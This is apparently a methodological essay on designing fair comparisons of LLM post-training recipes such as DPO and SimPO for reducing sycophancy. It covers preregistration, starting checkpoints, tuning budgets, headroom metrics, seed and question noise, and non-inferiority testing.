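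Their fourth study, registered on the OSF, shows how strict a plan can be. They had promised to hash every request to the models and log the hashes before the first evaluation that counted. Their software instead saved the hashes as each evaluation ran. They disclosed this beforehand as a change that affected no request or analysis, and did not call it a deviation. After they had read the results, an independent review using the coding tool Codex pointed out that any departure was a deviation under their own rules. Those rules also made every claim in the study descriptive if there was any deviation, so the claims could be reported only as observations, not as confirmed predictions.

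Xu and Chen accepted this and reran the analysis. They dropped the labels that had marked five of the study's 12 claims as meeting their criteria, though all 8,426 numbers stayed the same. They also point out that they already knew the results when they adopted the stricter reading.

Keeping to the rule was right, but the rule didn't distinguish minor deviations from serious ones. The missing log made it harder for outsiders to confirm that the requests had not changed, yet it carried the same penalty as switching the primary metric would have. The group could set consequences in advance that depend on the type of deviation. A missing log entry would need only disclosure. If a change could affect some scores, the group would report the results with and without it. Changing the primary metric, the decision rule or the sealed test would make the result exploratory. The colleague who holds the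 sealed test should classify each change when it happens, before anyone has seen the final scores.

### The argument over requiring registration

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) responds to van Miltenburg and colleagues' proposal to bring preregistration into NLP with a dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic. It assumes that reviewers assess every plan, so its concerns about reviewers' time apply to registered reports but not to a plan stored as a file in a repository.

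The sceptic first objects that NLP data usually exist before the study does. A medical researcher has to register a trial before the first patient enrols, but an NLP researcher can explore a public benchmark, find a hypothesis that fits and then register it. The supporter replies that registering before data collection would solve this and encourage people to build new test sets. The sceptic answers that few NLP papers introduce a new test set. This problem affects comparisons of recipes less, because the scores come from models that nobody has trained yet and the sealed test uses new questions. Still, no kind of record can rule out that a group secretly trained both recipes before registering.

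Another worry is that registration would discourage exploration. Søgaard and colleagues cite a study of a multilingual model which found, among other things, that knowledge transfers best between structurally similar languages. The researchers could hardly have predicted all the interesting results. The supporter of registration in Søgaard and colleagues' paper says that exploratory work wouldn't need it, but the sceptic expects registered studies to gain prestige and supervisors to steer students towards safe predictions. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest following an unexpected finding with a registered replication on new data.

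The sceptic also defends changing a hypothesis after seeing the results. Suppose one researcher expects a method to win, finds that a rival does better, and claims to have predicted it. Another with the same expectation keeps adding datasets until his favourite wins. The first researcher misdescribes her prediction, but her finding is more useful than his. The supporter would let her relabel the work as exploratory. Søgaard and colleagues agree, and add that the label should not affect whether a paper is accepted. This seems right for training recipes too, since the group loses nothing by reporting a surprise honestly.

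Søgaard and colleagues doubt that registration would produce many more negative results, because one convincing success is enough to show that a technique helps, while showing that it never helps would require testing every implementation. This is a fair point about general claims, but a comparison of recipes tests a narrower claim. Showing that recipe B did not beat recipe A from a given checkpoint with a given budget takes no more work than showing that it did.

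They also fear that people who have publicly predicted a result will become attached to it. A fixed decision rule limits how far such researchers can bend the interpretation, but they can still put more thought into tuning their favourite. Researchers could also start registering ideas to claim them before doing the work. Registries let researchers keep a plan private until the study ends, as van Miltenburg and colleagues note, but then other groups can't use the plan to avoid duplicating the work.

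Søgaard and colleagues would require registration only for confirmatory work in areas where society can tolerate little risk, such as legal or medical decision support. Extra checks reduce false findings but also lose some true ones, and Søgaard and colleagues argue that most mistakes in NLP waste only computing time and working hours before somebody corrects them. By that standard, a comparison that merely suggests what to study next doesn't need compulsory registration. The case for requiring it is much stronger when the result will decide how a company trains a widely used model. They found little evidence about the benefits of preregistration, and the one study they found on whether it increases trust in science was too small to settle the question.

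Exploratory analysis can also correct the impression left by a registered result. In Xu and Chen's second study, two automatically written prompts raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 34 points over the registered baseline. After seeing the outputs, Xu and Chen compared the prompts' scores with the best score from giving the same answer to every question. The prompts scored 54.0 and 54.5 per cent, and the constant answer scored 53.9 per cent. The registered gain was real, but the prompts did not detectably beat a constant answer. Xu and Chen labelled this comparison as descriptive, then registered it as a hypothesis for their third study, where automatically written prompts did beat the constant answer on one benchmark.

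## Which checkpoint do the recipes start from, and how much tuning does each get?

The plan for the sycophancy comparison names one starting checkpoint and allows 20 trials per recipe. Changing either entry can change which recipe wins.

### Why the weights have to be identical

A trained model's score reflects both the recipe and the model it started from. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) proposed simple preference optimisation (SimPO), a relative of DPO that needs no reference copy of the model. They trained two 7B Mistral models with each method and measured how often a judge preferred their answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for length. From the weaker model, which scored 8.4 per cent before this training, DPO reached 15.1 per cent and SimPO 21.5. From the stronger one, which started at 17.1 per cent, DPO reached 26.8 and SimPO 32.1. SimPO won by more than five points from either start, but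 comparing DPO from the stronger model with SimPO from the weaker one would have put DPO 5.3 points ahead.

The starting point also includes the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, and the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins. Meng and colleagues list a template mismatch as one possible reason their models lost accuracy in mathematics.

In DPO, the starting checkpoint usually serves as the reference model, which makes it part of the objective. The training data can also depend on the checkpoint, since researchers often have the starting model write the answers in the preference pairs. A group that plans to use several checkpoints should therefore freeze the procedure for making the data, because the data will differ across checkpoints.

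### A pretrained or an instruction-tuned start

A model that has only been pretrained is a poor starting point for the sycophancy test because it is not yet an assistant, so its "before" score would mean little. Meng and colleagues dealt with this by fine-tuning pretrained models on a public dataset of conversations, which anyone can inspect, and starting every preference method from the resulting checkpoints.

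An instruction-tuned model, which its developer has already trained to act as an assistant, is usually stronger and closer to what people deploy. But developers often don't disclose how they did this training. Meng and colleagues could not tell whether their instruction-tuned models had been trained with SFT alone or with reinforcement learning as well. If the developer had already trained the group's 7B model to resist sycophancy, recipe A might look useless only because it repeated that training.

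Which method scores higher can depend on the kind of starting checkpoint. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, tuned DPO and SimPO on four checkpoints and used the same length-corrected measure. SimPO led by 2.6 and 9.9 points when starting from the two checkpoints they had fine-tuned from pretrained models, while DPO led by 2.5 and 0.5 points when starting from the two instruction-tuned ones. However, the training data also differed. The instruction-tuned models were trained on answers they had written themselves, and the two answers in each pair were closer in length, which Pan and colleagues suspect reduced the benefit of SimPO's built-in length correction.

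Changing only the training data can reverse which recipe scores higher. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* that, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, SimPO beat DPO by 12 points when a 70B model ranked the training answers but lost by 6 when an 8B model did. When training started from Mistral instead, SimPO lost by 7 even with the 70B model's rankings.

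The starting checkpoint can also affect whether a recipe meets a capability floor. Meng and colleagues tested KTO, a method that learns from single answers labelled good or bad, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. It raised accuracy from 28 to 39 per cent when training started from the weaker Mistral model, but lowered it from 69 to 57 per cent when training started from Llama-3-Instruct. KTO would therefore pass any floor on mathematics with Mistral but fail most with Llama-3-Instruct. If the group has the resources, it should use one weaker and one stronger checkpoint and report the results separately.

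### Rankings across model sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) examined whether rankings carry over between sizes of the same model. Li built OXRL, a framework in which all methods share the same data pipeline and evaluation code. In about 240 runs, Li compared eight algorithms on instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, and compared plain DPO with 19 variants on the 1.5-billion-weight model. The main benchmark was GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, and the training data came from its training set.

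The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the five methods that Li ran at both 1.5B and 7B. All five learn from a fixed dataset. IPO is another relative of DPO. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the expected format, while flexible scoring takes the last number in the output as the answer.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 31.2 | 75.8 | – |
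| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under strict scoring, SimPO goes from last of these five to first. Among all eight methods at 1.5B, CISPO, a reinforcement learning method, ranked below SimPO because it failed almost completely, scoring 5 per cent. Li ran no reinforcement learning at 3B or 7B, so all eight methods can be ranked only at the two smaller sizes.

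Under flexible scoring, SimPO is fourth of five at 7B, so much of its rise comes from how it formats answers, as Li acknowledges. Other ranking changes appear under both scoring rules. SFT falls from first at 1.5B to last at 7B, and DPO rises from fourth to second or first, depending on the rule.

The evidence at 7B is thin. SimPO leads DPO by 26 problems out of 1,319, and each score is in effect a single run. Li reports two seeds, but their results are identical because a bug kept the software from passing the seed to the component that orders the training examples. After discovering this, Li retrained all five methods at 1.5B with three working seeds, and some at 3B, but none at 7B. At 3B, two working seeds of DPO scored 16.5 and 12.4 per cent, a gap twice as large as SimPO's lead at 7B.

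The training method changed along with model size. Li trained every weight of the smaller models, but at 7B used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. At 3B, LoRA and full training gave similar scores, which makes LoRA a less likely explanation for the new ranking. Li could not rule it out, because the available hardware could not handle full training at 7B.

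Li's other main result is that none of the 19 variants was significantly better than plain DPO at 1.5B, with five seeds each. Most of these comparisons are inconclusive and don't show that the variants perform equally well, because the test could detect only very large differences. Li lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026 to account for the 19 comparisons. Plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a variant needed a lead of roughly six points to pass. The best one, ORPO, led by 4.1. Li claims an 80 per cent chance of detecting one-point differences, which is impossible with that much spread and five seeds. In addition, 12 of the 20 methods ended training with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, so it is unclear how many of the 100 runs were independent.

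### An unusual setting for SimPO

The only significant difference was that SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO. However, Li tuned none of the methods. In the main comparison, every method had the same learning rate, and DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO all had β = 0.1, even though β multiplies different quantities in different methods. In DPO, it multiplies a total over all the tokens of an answer, measured relative to the reference copy, while in SimPO it multiplies a per-token average, which is much smaller.

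For one preference pair, SimPO's loss is −log σ(βg − γ). Here g is the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, γ is a margin that g, scaled by β, should exceed, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training weights the pair by σ(γ − βg), which should shrink as g grows, so that pairs the model already separates well have less influence.

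| | g = 0 | g = 1 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2.5, γ = 1.4 (Meng and colleagues, for Llama-3-Instruct) | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 (Li) | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

With Li's setting, the weight hardly changes. It would fall to one half only at g = γ/β = 5, where a typical token in the preferred answer would be about 150 times as probable as one in the rejected answer. Training therefore continues to weight every pair almost equally, whatever the model has learned. This could explain the poor results on small models, though Li did not test it.

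Other researchers have used much larger values. Meng and colleagues searched 2.0 and 2.5, Chen, Liu and colleagues searched 2.5 to 10, and *Dr. SoW* (2024) went up to 18. The lowest value in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) is 0.3, three times Li's. *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that SimPO is highly sensitive to β, while *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) calls it robust but recommends 1.0 to 1.5, at least ten times Li's.

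Li writes that the DPO variants used their published defaults, but the only setting listed for SimPO is 0.1. SimPO scored 38.2 per cent in the comparison of variants and 38.7 per cent in the main comparison, which suggests that both comparisons used 0.1.

Li found that SimPO with an unusually low β did badly on small models and well on a larger one. The result doesn't show that SimPO is worse than DPO at 1.5B, or that the order of well-tuned methods reverses with size. Trying four values of β at both sizes would do much to settle both questions. It would take about 23 GPU-hours at the speeds Li reports, a tenth of what the whole study used.

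### Settings that suit one size and not another

Using the same settings at every model size doesn't keep the quality of the tuning constant. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B, with DPO at various learning rates and values of β. The 4B model trained with the best settings would beat the one trained with the worst in an estimated 84.5 per cent of head-to-head comparisons of their answers, but would beat the model from before DPO in only about 73 per cent. The worst settings left the model worse than before DPO.

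All five model sizes shared nine settings, which Mahadik and colleagues ranked for each size by scores on conversational benchmarks. They compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the opposite order. The 0.6B and 1.7B models agreed fairly well, at 0.70, and the 4B, 8B and 14B models agreed with each other at 0.48 to 0.82. Correlations between the two groups ranged from −0.13 to −0.72. With nine settings, a correlation has to be about 0.7 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, and each setting had only one training seed, so the individual figures are weak evidence, though all six correlations between the groups were negative.

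Reusing a setting at a different model size or on a different dataset can give poor results. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best of nine settings at 1.7B was the worst at 4B across all eleven benchmarks. Settings chosen on one preference dataset were also the best on another at 0.6B, but they were the worst at 8B and 14B.

These results offer another explanation for Li's reversal. A method can appear to overtake its rivals as models grow because the shared setting suits it better at the larger size. The shared setting may also explain why SFT gained less than a point at 7B under strict scoring. Li's learning rate for SFT was a twentieth of Meng and colleagues' and a thirtieth of Mahadik and colleagues', although both of those groups fine-tuned pretrained models. The sycophancy group should therefore retune both recipes at every starting checkpoint.

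Retuning doesn't require completing every training run. About 30 per cent of the way through training, the ranking of settings already correlated with the final one at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on the model's size. At 4B, the setting that led at that point also finished first. The group could start 20 runs per recipe and finish only the best five, provided the plan fixes the cut-off. This rule would disadvantage a recipe whose benefits appear late, so the group should first check with a few full runs that early scores predict final ones for both recipes. Validation loss, the training objective measured on unused preference pairs, is a poor substitute for benchmark scores. At 0.6B, choosing by validation loss picked the worst setting for conversation.

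### Three meanings of equal tuning

The simplest rule is to give each recipe the same number of tuning trials. This is easy to check, but recipes differ in how many settings need tuning. Twenty trials cover DPO's β and learning rate fairly densely. SimPO adds γ, so the same 20 trials are spread over three settings. The search range also matters, because 20 trials are of little use if the range excludes every good value.

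For methods that generate new answers during training, giving each recipe equal computing time has very different results from giving each an equal number of trials. In their report on Tülu 3, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) put a PPO run at about 28 hours on two nodes (servers with several graphics processors each) and a DPO run at about 4 hours on one, or 56 node-hours against 4. Twenty trials each would take 1,120 node-hours for PPO and 80 for DPO. If each method had 80 node-hours, DPO would get 20 trials and PPO would complete only one. In Li's study at 1.5B, a run of SGRPO, a reinforcement learning method, took 2.8 GPU-hours and a DPO run took 0.33, so equal computing time would have allowed DPO about eight times as many trials.

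The third possible measure is researcher hours. Much tuning consists of reading outputs, finding bugs and deciding what to try next, which neither the number of trials nor computing time captures. Equal hours would still favor a team's own method, because the team knows it better and achieves more per hour. An established method also has a less visible advantage, because years of published work have already narrowed the range of sensible hyperparameter values.

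No budget is equal in all three senses, so the choice should depend on what the comparison is for. A company with a fixed amount of hardware needs to know which recipe works better for the same computing time. Someone studying what each method can achieve should give both enough trials for their scores to level off. SFT and DPO runs take about the same time, 14 and 20 minutes in Li's 1.5B experiments, so the sycophancy group can reasonably give each the same number of trials. It should also record computing time and keep a rough log of the hours spent working on each recipe. The computing time should include evaluation, which took 29 per cent of the total in Mahadik and colleagues' study.

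### Budgets in published comparisons

In published comparisons, researchers often say they tuned every method carefully, but list very different numbers of settings for each. The table shows the number of combinations of method-specific settings, excluding learning rates, on the assumption that the researchers tried them all.

| Paper | DPO | SimPO | Other methods the paper proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
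| Meng and colleagues | 3 | 12 (proposed here) | – |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues | 2 | 6 | 10 for a DPO variant, 30 for a SimPO variant |
| Pan and colleagues | 7 | 12 | not listed separately |
| *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* | 3 | 15 | 15 for a DPO variant, 16 for a SimPO variant |

All four papers try the fewest settings for DPO. A method with an extra hyperparameter needs more trials to cover it, but the method that gets more trials still has an advantage. Meng and colleagues themselves warn that earlier work may have reported weak baselines because it underestimated the importance of tuning.

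Pan and colleagues' search shows that the number of trials can matter less than their range. They first fixed the learning rate and tried seven values of β for DPO and what appear to be 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. They then tried four more learning rates with the two best settings for each method. For both checkpoints fine-tuned from pretrained models, the best β for DPO was 0.005, the lowest value tried. A lower value might have done better, and these were the two cases in which DPO lost to SimPO. SimPO's search had the same problem at all four checkpoints, where the best β was 2.5, the highest value tried. The plan should therefore include a rule for widening the range when the best setting lies at its edge, and it should allow both recipes the extra trials.

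### Reporting the result for every budget

Instead of defending one budget, researchers can show how the comparison changes with the budget. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the best score that a researcher could expect after n trials, for a range of values of n. Suppose the group has run N trials with randomly drawn settings and sorted the scores from lowest, v₁, to highest, v_N. The estimate is:

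E(best of n) = Σ vᵢ × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ], summed over i from 1 to N.

The term in square brackets is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of n scores drawn at random from the N, with repeats allowed. It equals the probability that all n draws rank i or lower, (i/N)ⁿ, minus the probability that they all rank below i, ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ.

For example, suppose five trials of recipe A scored 66, 68, 70, 71 and 72, and five trials of recipe B scored 52, 60, 68, 73 and 77. The expected best scores are:

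| Trials | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| 3 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| 5 | 71.6 | 75.2 |

Recipe A is the better choice for someone who can do only one run, and recipe B for someone who can do three. Reporting only the best scores, 72 and 77, would hide this. If the recipes need different amounts of compute per run, readers can compare the two columns at different rows. For example, if one run of recipe B took as much compute as three of recipe A, the fair comparison for a small budget would be 66.0 for recipe B against 71.1 for recipe A.

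The formula allows repeats, so it gives recipe B 75.2 for five trials even though the best of the five scored 77. Its estimates are more trustworthy when n is well below N. It also assumes independent trials. Random search meets that condition, but choosing each setting after seeing the last score does not. In simulations by Mahadik and colleagues, such adaptive methods beat random search only with a generous budget, so a group with few trials loses little by drawing settings at random. These are development scores, so the winner still depends on the sealed test.

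### Tuning ranges and checkpoints fixed in advance

A curve over budgets still depends on the range from which the group drew the settings. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for the algorithms that update a network's weights. Its benchmark, AlgoPerf, measures how long an entry takes to reach a target score on several workloads, each made up of a model, a dataset and a target. AlgoPerf treats tuning as part of the entry. Under one set of rules, entrants submit a single range of hyperparameters for all workloads, and the organisers try a fixed number of settings from it. Under the other, there are no separate tuning trials, and any tuning the algorithm does counts towards its time.

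AlgoPerf also has held-out workloads, which are variants of the known ones. The organisers draw them at random after the entries are final, so entrants can't tailor a method or its range to them.

The sycophancy group could borrow both ideas. It would freeze a hyperparameter range for each recipe, ideally after asking people who know the method to check it. Such a check would probably have caught a β of 0.1 for SimPO. The colleague who holds the sealed test would then pick an additional starting checkpoint that the group had never trained, and each recipe would get 20 random draws from its frozen range. If recipe B won on the original checkpoint and lost on the new one, its range might have been tailored to the first model, or which recipe is better might depend on the starting checkpoint. Either way, the group would have no grounds for recommending recipe B for models it had not tried.

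## How is the change from before to after training measured?

The group tests the starting checkpoint as well as the finished models, but when both recipes share that checkpoint, its score drops out of the comparison between them. If the checkpoint scores S, recipe A finishes at A and recipe B at B, the difference between their gains is:

(A − S) − (B − S) = A − B

For example, if both recipes start from 55 per cent and recipe A finishes at 75 and recipe B at 77, the gains are 20 and 22 points. If the starting score had been measured as 50, the gains would be 25 and 27, and recipe B would still lead by two points. An error in the starting score therefore can't favour either recipe, provided the group uses the same starting score for both.

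Some studies report a separate "before" score for each seed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), for instance, gives scores before and after DPO for each of five seeds and calculates the gain within each. If the "before" scores come from different checkpoints, they cancel out when two recipes' gains are compared only if both recipes continue from the same checkpoint for each seed.

### What the starting score is for

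Two training recipes with final scores of 75 and 77 both improved the model if it started at 55, but both made it worse if it started at 80. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on two sets of ordinary instructions that contained no safety questions. In all four combinations, the model complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning. Final scores alone would have shown which dataset was safer, but not that both made the models less safe.

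Whether a model improved can also depend on the benchmark. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics was less harmful than its starting checkpoint on one safety benchmark and more harmful on another.

Without a measurement from before training, researchers may also credit training with something the model already had. Chen, Le and colleagues found that 1 per cent of the active features inside a Qwen model received 42.7 per cent of the weight in their map of its internal activity. The concentration was the same before and after reinforcement learning, but someone who examined the model only afterwards could have mistaken it for an effect of the training.

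The starting score also shows when a ceiling limits improvement, since a model that starts at 96 per cent can gain at most four points. The group needs this score to check the capability floors as well.

When researchers pool results from several checkpoints, the starting scores cancel if every recipe runs from every checkpoint and the differences between recipes are averaged. If some runs are missing, gains over the starting scores are safer to compare than final scores. In the SimPO study, for example, DPO from the stronger Mistral model has a final score 5.3 points higher than SimPO from the weaker one, but SimPO's gain is 3.4 points larger, which at least puts the recipes in the right order. Comparing gains only partly corrects for the missing runs, because the same recipe may add more points to one model than to another.

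### Raw gain and share of headroom closed

The raw gain is the score after training minus the score before. It treats five points the same way wherever they occur, although going from 90 to 95 per cent removes half of the remaining failures and going from 40 to 45 removes a twelfth. The share of headroom closed allows for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

share closed = (after − before) / (perfect score − before)

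The change can be measured as the share of headroom that training closes. Headroom is the gap between the score before training and the maximum score of 1. A rise from 0.40 to 0.70 closes 0.30/0.60, or 50 per cent, of the headroom, and a rise from 0.85 to 0.90 closes 0.05/0.15, or 33 per cent. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, uses this measure to score recipes.

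On a single benchmark, raw gain and the share of headroom closed rank the recipes in the same order, because every recipe starts with the same headroom (the gap between the starting score and a perfect 1.0). The two measures can disagree when averaged over several benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks start at 0.40 and 0.90. Recipe A raises only the first, to 0.60, and recipe B raises only the second, to 0.95. Recipe A has the larger average gain, 10 points against 2.5, but recipe B closes a larger average share of the headroom, 25 per cent against 17.

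The plan therefore has to name one of them. Hofman and colleagues give a starker example of how much this kind of choice matters. Predictions of whether a social media post will get at least ten reposts can be almost 100 per cent accurate, because few posts do. With the same data, predictions of the number of reposts explain only about 35 per cent of the variation.

The share of headroom closed becomes unstable near the ceiling. A gain of one percentage point closes 1.7 per cent of the headroom when the starting score is 0.40, 6.7 per cent when it is 0.85 and 33 per cent when it is 0.97. On a test of 200 questions, a model with a true rate of 0.97 will often get a starting score of 0.96 or 0.98, a difference of four questions. If it scores 0.98 after training, the recipe has closed half of the headroom in the first case and none in the second. Errors in the answer key may also make a perfect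 score impossible. If 5 per cent of the key is wrong, a model that starts at 0.90 and then answers everything correctly will close only half of the measured headroom.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner used only benchmarks on which the model scored above 0.05 and below 0.9 before training. They set the lower limit because a score near zero may mean that the model lacks the ability to do the task.

### Averaging over benchmarks

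The arithmetic mean of 50 and 33 per cent is 42 per cent, and the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 41 per cent. The two averages differ more when the results are uneven. A recipe that closes 80 per cent of the headroom on one benchmark and 3 per cent on the other has an arithmetic mean of 41.5 per cent, slightly above that of a recipe that closes 40 per cent on both. But its geometric mean is 15.5 per cent, while the second recipe's is 40 per cent. The geometric mean suits a group that wants improvement on every benchmark and does not want a large success on one to make up for a failure on another.

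However, a geometric mean can't handle negative numbers sensibly, so researchers usually count any fall as zero, which makes the combined score zero. If the second benchmark in the first example falls from 0.85 to 0.84, the arithmetic mean is still 22 per cent, but the geometric mean drops from 41 per cent to zero. With 200 questions, that fall is two answers, and even a recipe that truly adds two points on the second benchmark would get a combined score of zero about one time in five, assuming that training changes the result on a tenth of the questions. A fall to 0.40 would also give a combined score of zero, so the score can't distinguish a small fall from a large one.

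The order of the calculations also affects the result. Suppose two seeds both reach 0.70 on the first benchmark and reach 0.84 and 0.90 on the second. Combining the benchmarks for each seed and then averaging gives 20 per cent, while averaging the seeds first and then combining the benchmarks gives 26 per cent. For the two sycophancy recipes, the simplest choice is the specimen plan's single primary metric, measured in percentage points. A group that needs several benchmarks could use the arithmetic mean and set a separate floor for each benchmark.

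### Noise from questions and noise from seeds

Item noise comes from the choice of test questions and shrinks as more questions are used. Training-seed noise comes from the random choices in training, and more training runs reduce it.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to reduce item noise by comparing two models question by question. Difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out, as it does between variants of one recipe. Dividing the variance of the per-question score differences by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the standard error of the lead. Suppose two models score 75 and 77 per cent on the 400 sealed questions. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 3.0 points. If one model is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, the paired calculation gives 2.2 points, with no extra testing.

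Detecting a three-point difference between two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 takes about 727 questions, not the 969 given in Miller's sample-size example. The example uses a variance of 1/9, which corresponds to a correlation of one third, when it should use 1/12. It also assumes that each question gets a continuous score with no randomness in the answer. If answers are instead either right or wrong and the two models differ on a fifth of the questions, detecting the same difference takes about 1,700 questions.

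Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent questions. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. If the sealed test uses four different ways to dispute each of 100 facts, the group should treat the 400 questions as 100 clusters, not as independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases.

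Sampling a model's answers adds further noise, because the model may answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much averaging can reduce this noise on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. Two models that score around 50 per cent must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable if their scores are treated as independent, and by 8 if the scores are paired. If the scores are paired, also averaging many answers to each problem reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

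The specimen plan avoids sampling noise by always taking the most likely token. Miller advises against lowering sampling randomness just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour being tested and can make scores vary more between questions. If users will get sampled answers, the group should test sampled answers and ask each question several times.

Question-level statistics can show that two particular models differ, but they don't account for seed noise, so they can't show that the training recipes differ. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in training seed. On one benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than chance would explain, so a comparison with one run per recipe could have found a significant difference between two runs of the same recipe.

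The size of the seed noise varies widely:

- In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), the standard deviation between seeds was only 0.4 to 0.6 points on an average of six mathematics benchmarks.
- Li's working seeds give standard deviations of 0.3 to 2.2 points for the five methods at 1.5B, and 2.8 for the two DPO runs at 3B. Li's published figures are lower because they divide by the number of runs instead of one less, which matters with two or three runs.
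- In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues report, five runs with the same data and settings had harmfulness scores from 73 to 82 per cent. That range suggests a standard deviation of about four points, though some of it may come from sampled answers.
- In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error of 3.4 points expected from a 1,000-question benchmark.

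Recipes can also differ in how noisy they are. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), DPO results varied less between seeds than SFT results on all three models tested. GRPO has an additional source of variation because it trains on answers that the model samples during training. A group should therefore estimate the noise for each recipe in a pilot.

To support a claim that one recipe's lead over another would hold on new runs and new questions, the standard error of that lead has to include the noise from both. It is √(2s²/k + w²/N), where s is the standard deviation between seeds on a fixed test, k is the number of runs per recipe, w is the standard deviation across questions of the recipes' true difference in success rate, and N is the number of questions. With s = 2 points, w = 20 points, five runs per recipe and 400 questions, the standard error is 1.6 points,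 compared with 1.3 from seeds alone. Adding seeds can't reduce it below one point without more questions.

Giving both recipes the same seeds sometimes reduces the noise further. *The Illusion of Diversity* compared GRPO with a newer method, VEPO, on three shared seeds. Based on the spread of each method's scores at 1.5B, independent runs would have produced leads with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The actual leads were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, with a standard deviation below 0.2. Three pairs are too few to estimate the reduction well, and the sycophancy group may not get a similar benefit. Its recipes use different data and objectives, so the same seed won't produce the same random choices.

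### How many runs are enough?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. To detect a difference of δ points with 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each recipe needs about this many runs:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/δ² ≈ 15.7 × s²/δ²

With a standard deviation of two points between seeds, detecting a one-point difference takes about 63 runs per recipe, and detecting a three-point difference takes seven.

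| Difference to detect | s = 1 point | s = 2 points | s = 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16 | 63 | 252 |
| 2 points | 4 | 16 | 63 |
| 3 points | 2 | 7 | 28 |

The smallest run counts in the table are slightly too low, because the group must also estimate the standard deviation from the same few runs. Seven runs per recipe give about 73 per cent power, and eight give roughly 80 per cent. The calculation also leaves out item noise.

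Showing that a recipe improved on the starting checkpoint takes half as many runs as comparing two recipes, because the checkpoint is a fixed set of weights with no seed noise.

Under the specimen plan, recipe B wins only if the whole confidence interval for its lead is above five points, so δ in the formula must be the amount by which the true lead exceeds five. With five seeds per recipe and a standard deviation of two points, recipe B would need a true lead of about nine points to have an 80 per cent chance of winning. If the group expects a lead of six, it should add runs or choose a smaller margin before it freezes the plan.

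Showing that two training methods perform equally well also requires enough runs. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) compared a less resource-intensive version of LoRA with the full version over eight paired seeds. On one task, the average difference was 0.30 points, but the interval ran from −2.04 to 2.64, so the result could not establish that the two were equivalent within two points.

### Capability floors as tests of non-inferiority

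The specimen plan lets a recipe lose at most two points on general knowledge. Researchers often check a limit like this by looking for a statistically significant loss and passing the model if they find none. This makes it easier to pass with a small test, because a loss is rarely statistically significant when the test has few questions.

A non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use for new treatments, reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that the score has not fallen too far, as Xu and Chen's rule for "not meaningfully worse" did. The change passes this floor only if the lower end of its 90 per cent confidence interval is above −2 points, which corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. A small test set then makes passing harder because it widens the interval.

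The margin for claiming equivalence has to be set before the results are seen. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest margin that each of its results would have satisfied, but because these margins come from the data, it treats them only as limits on how large an effect could be, not as proof of equivalence.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculated how many questions such tests need. The study concerns compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, but the statistics are the same. In a preregistered audit of 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, Singh found none that had declared a numerical margin in advance. The required number of questions is:

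N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d/m²

Here m is the margin and d is again the share of questions that only one of the two versions gets right. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, d was typically 0.14, so a two-point margin requires 2,164 questions.

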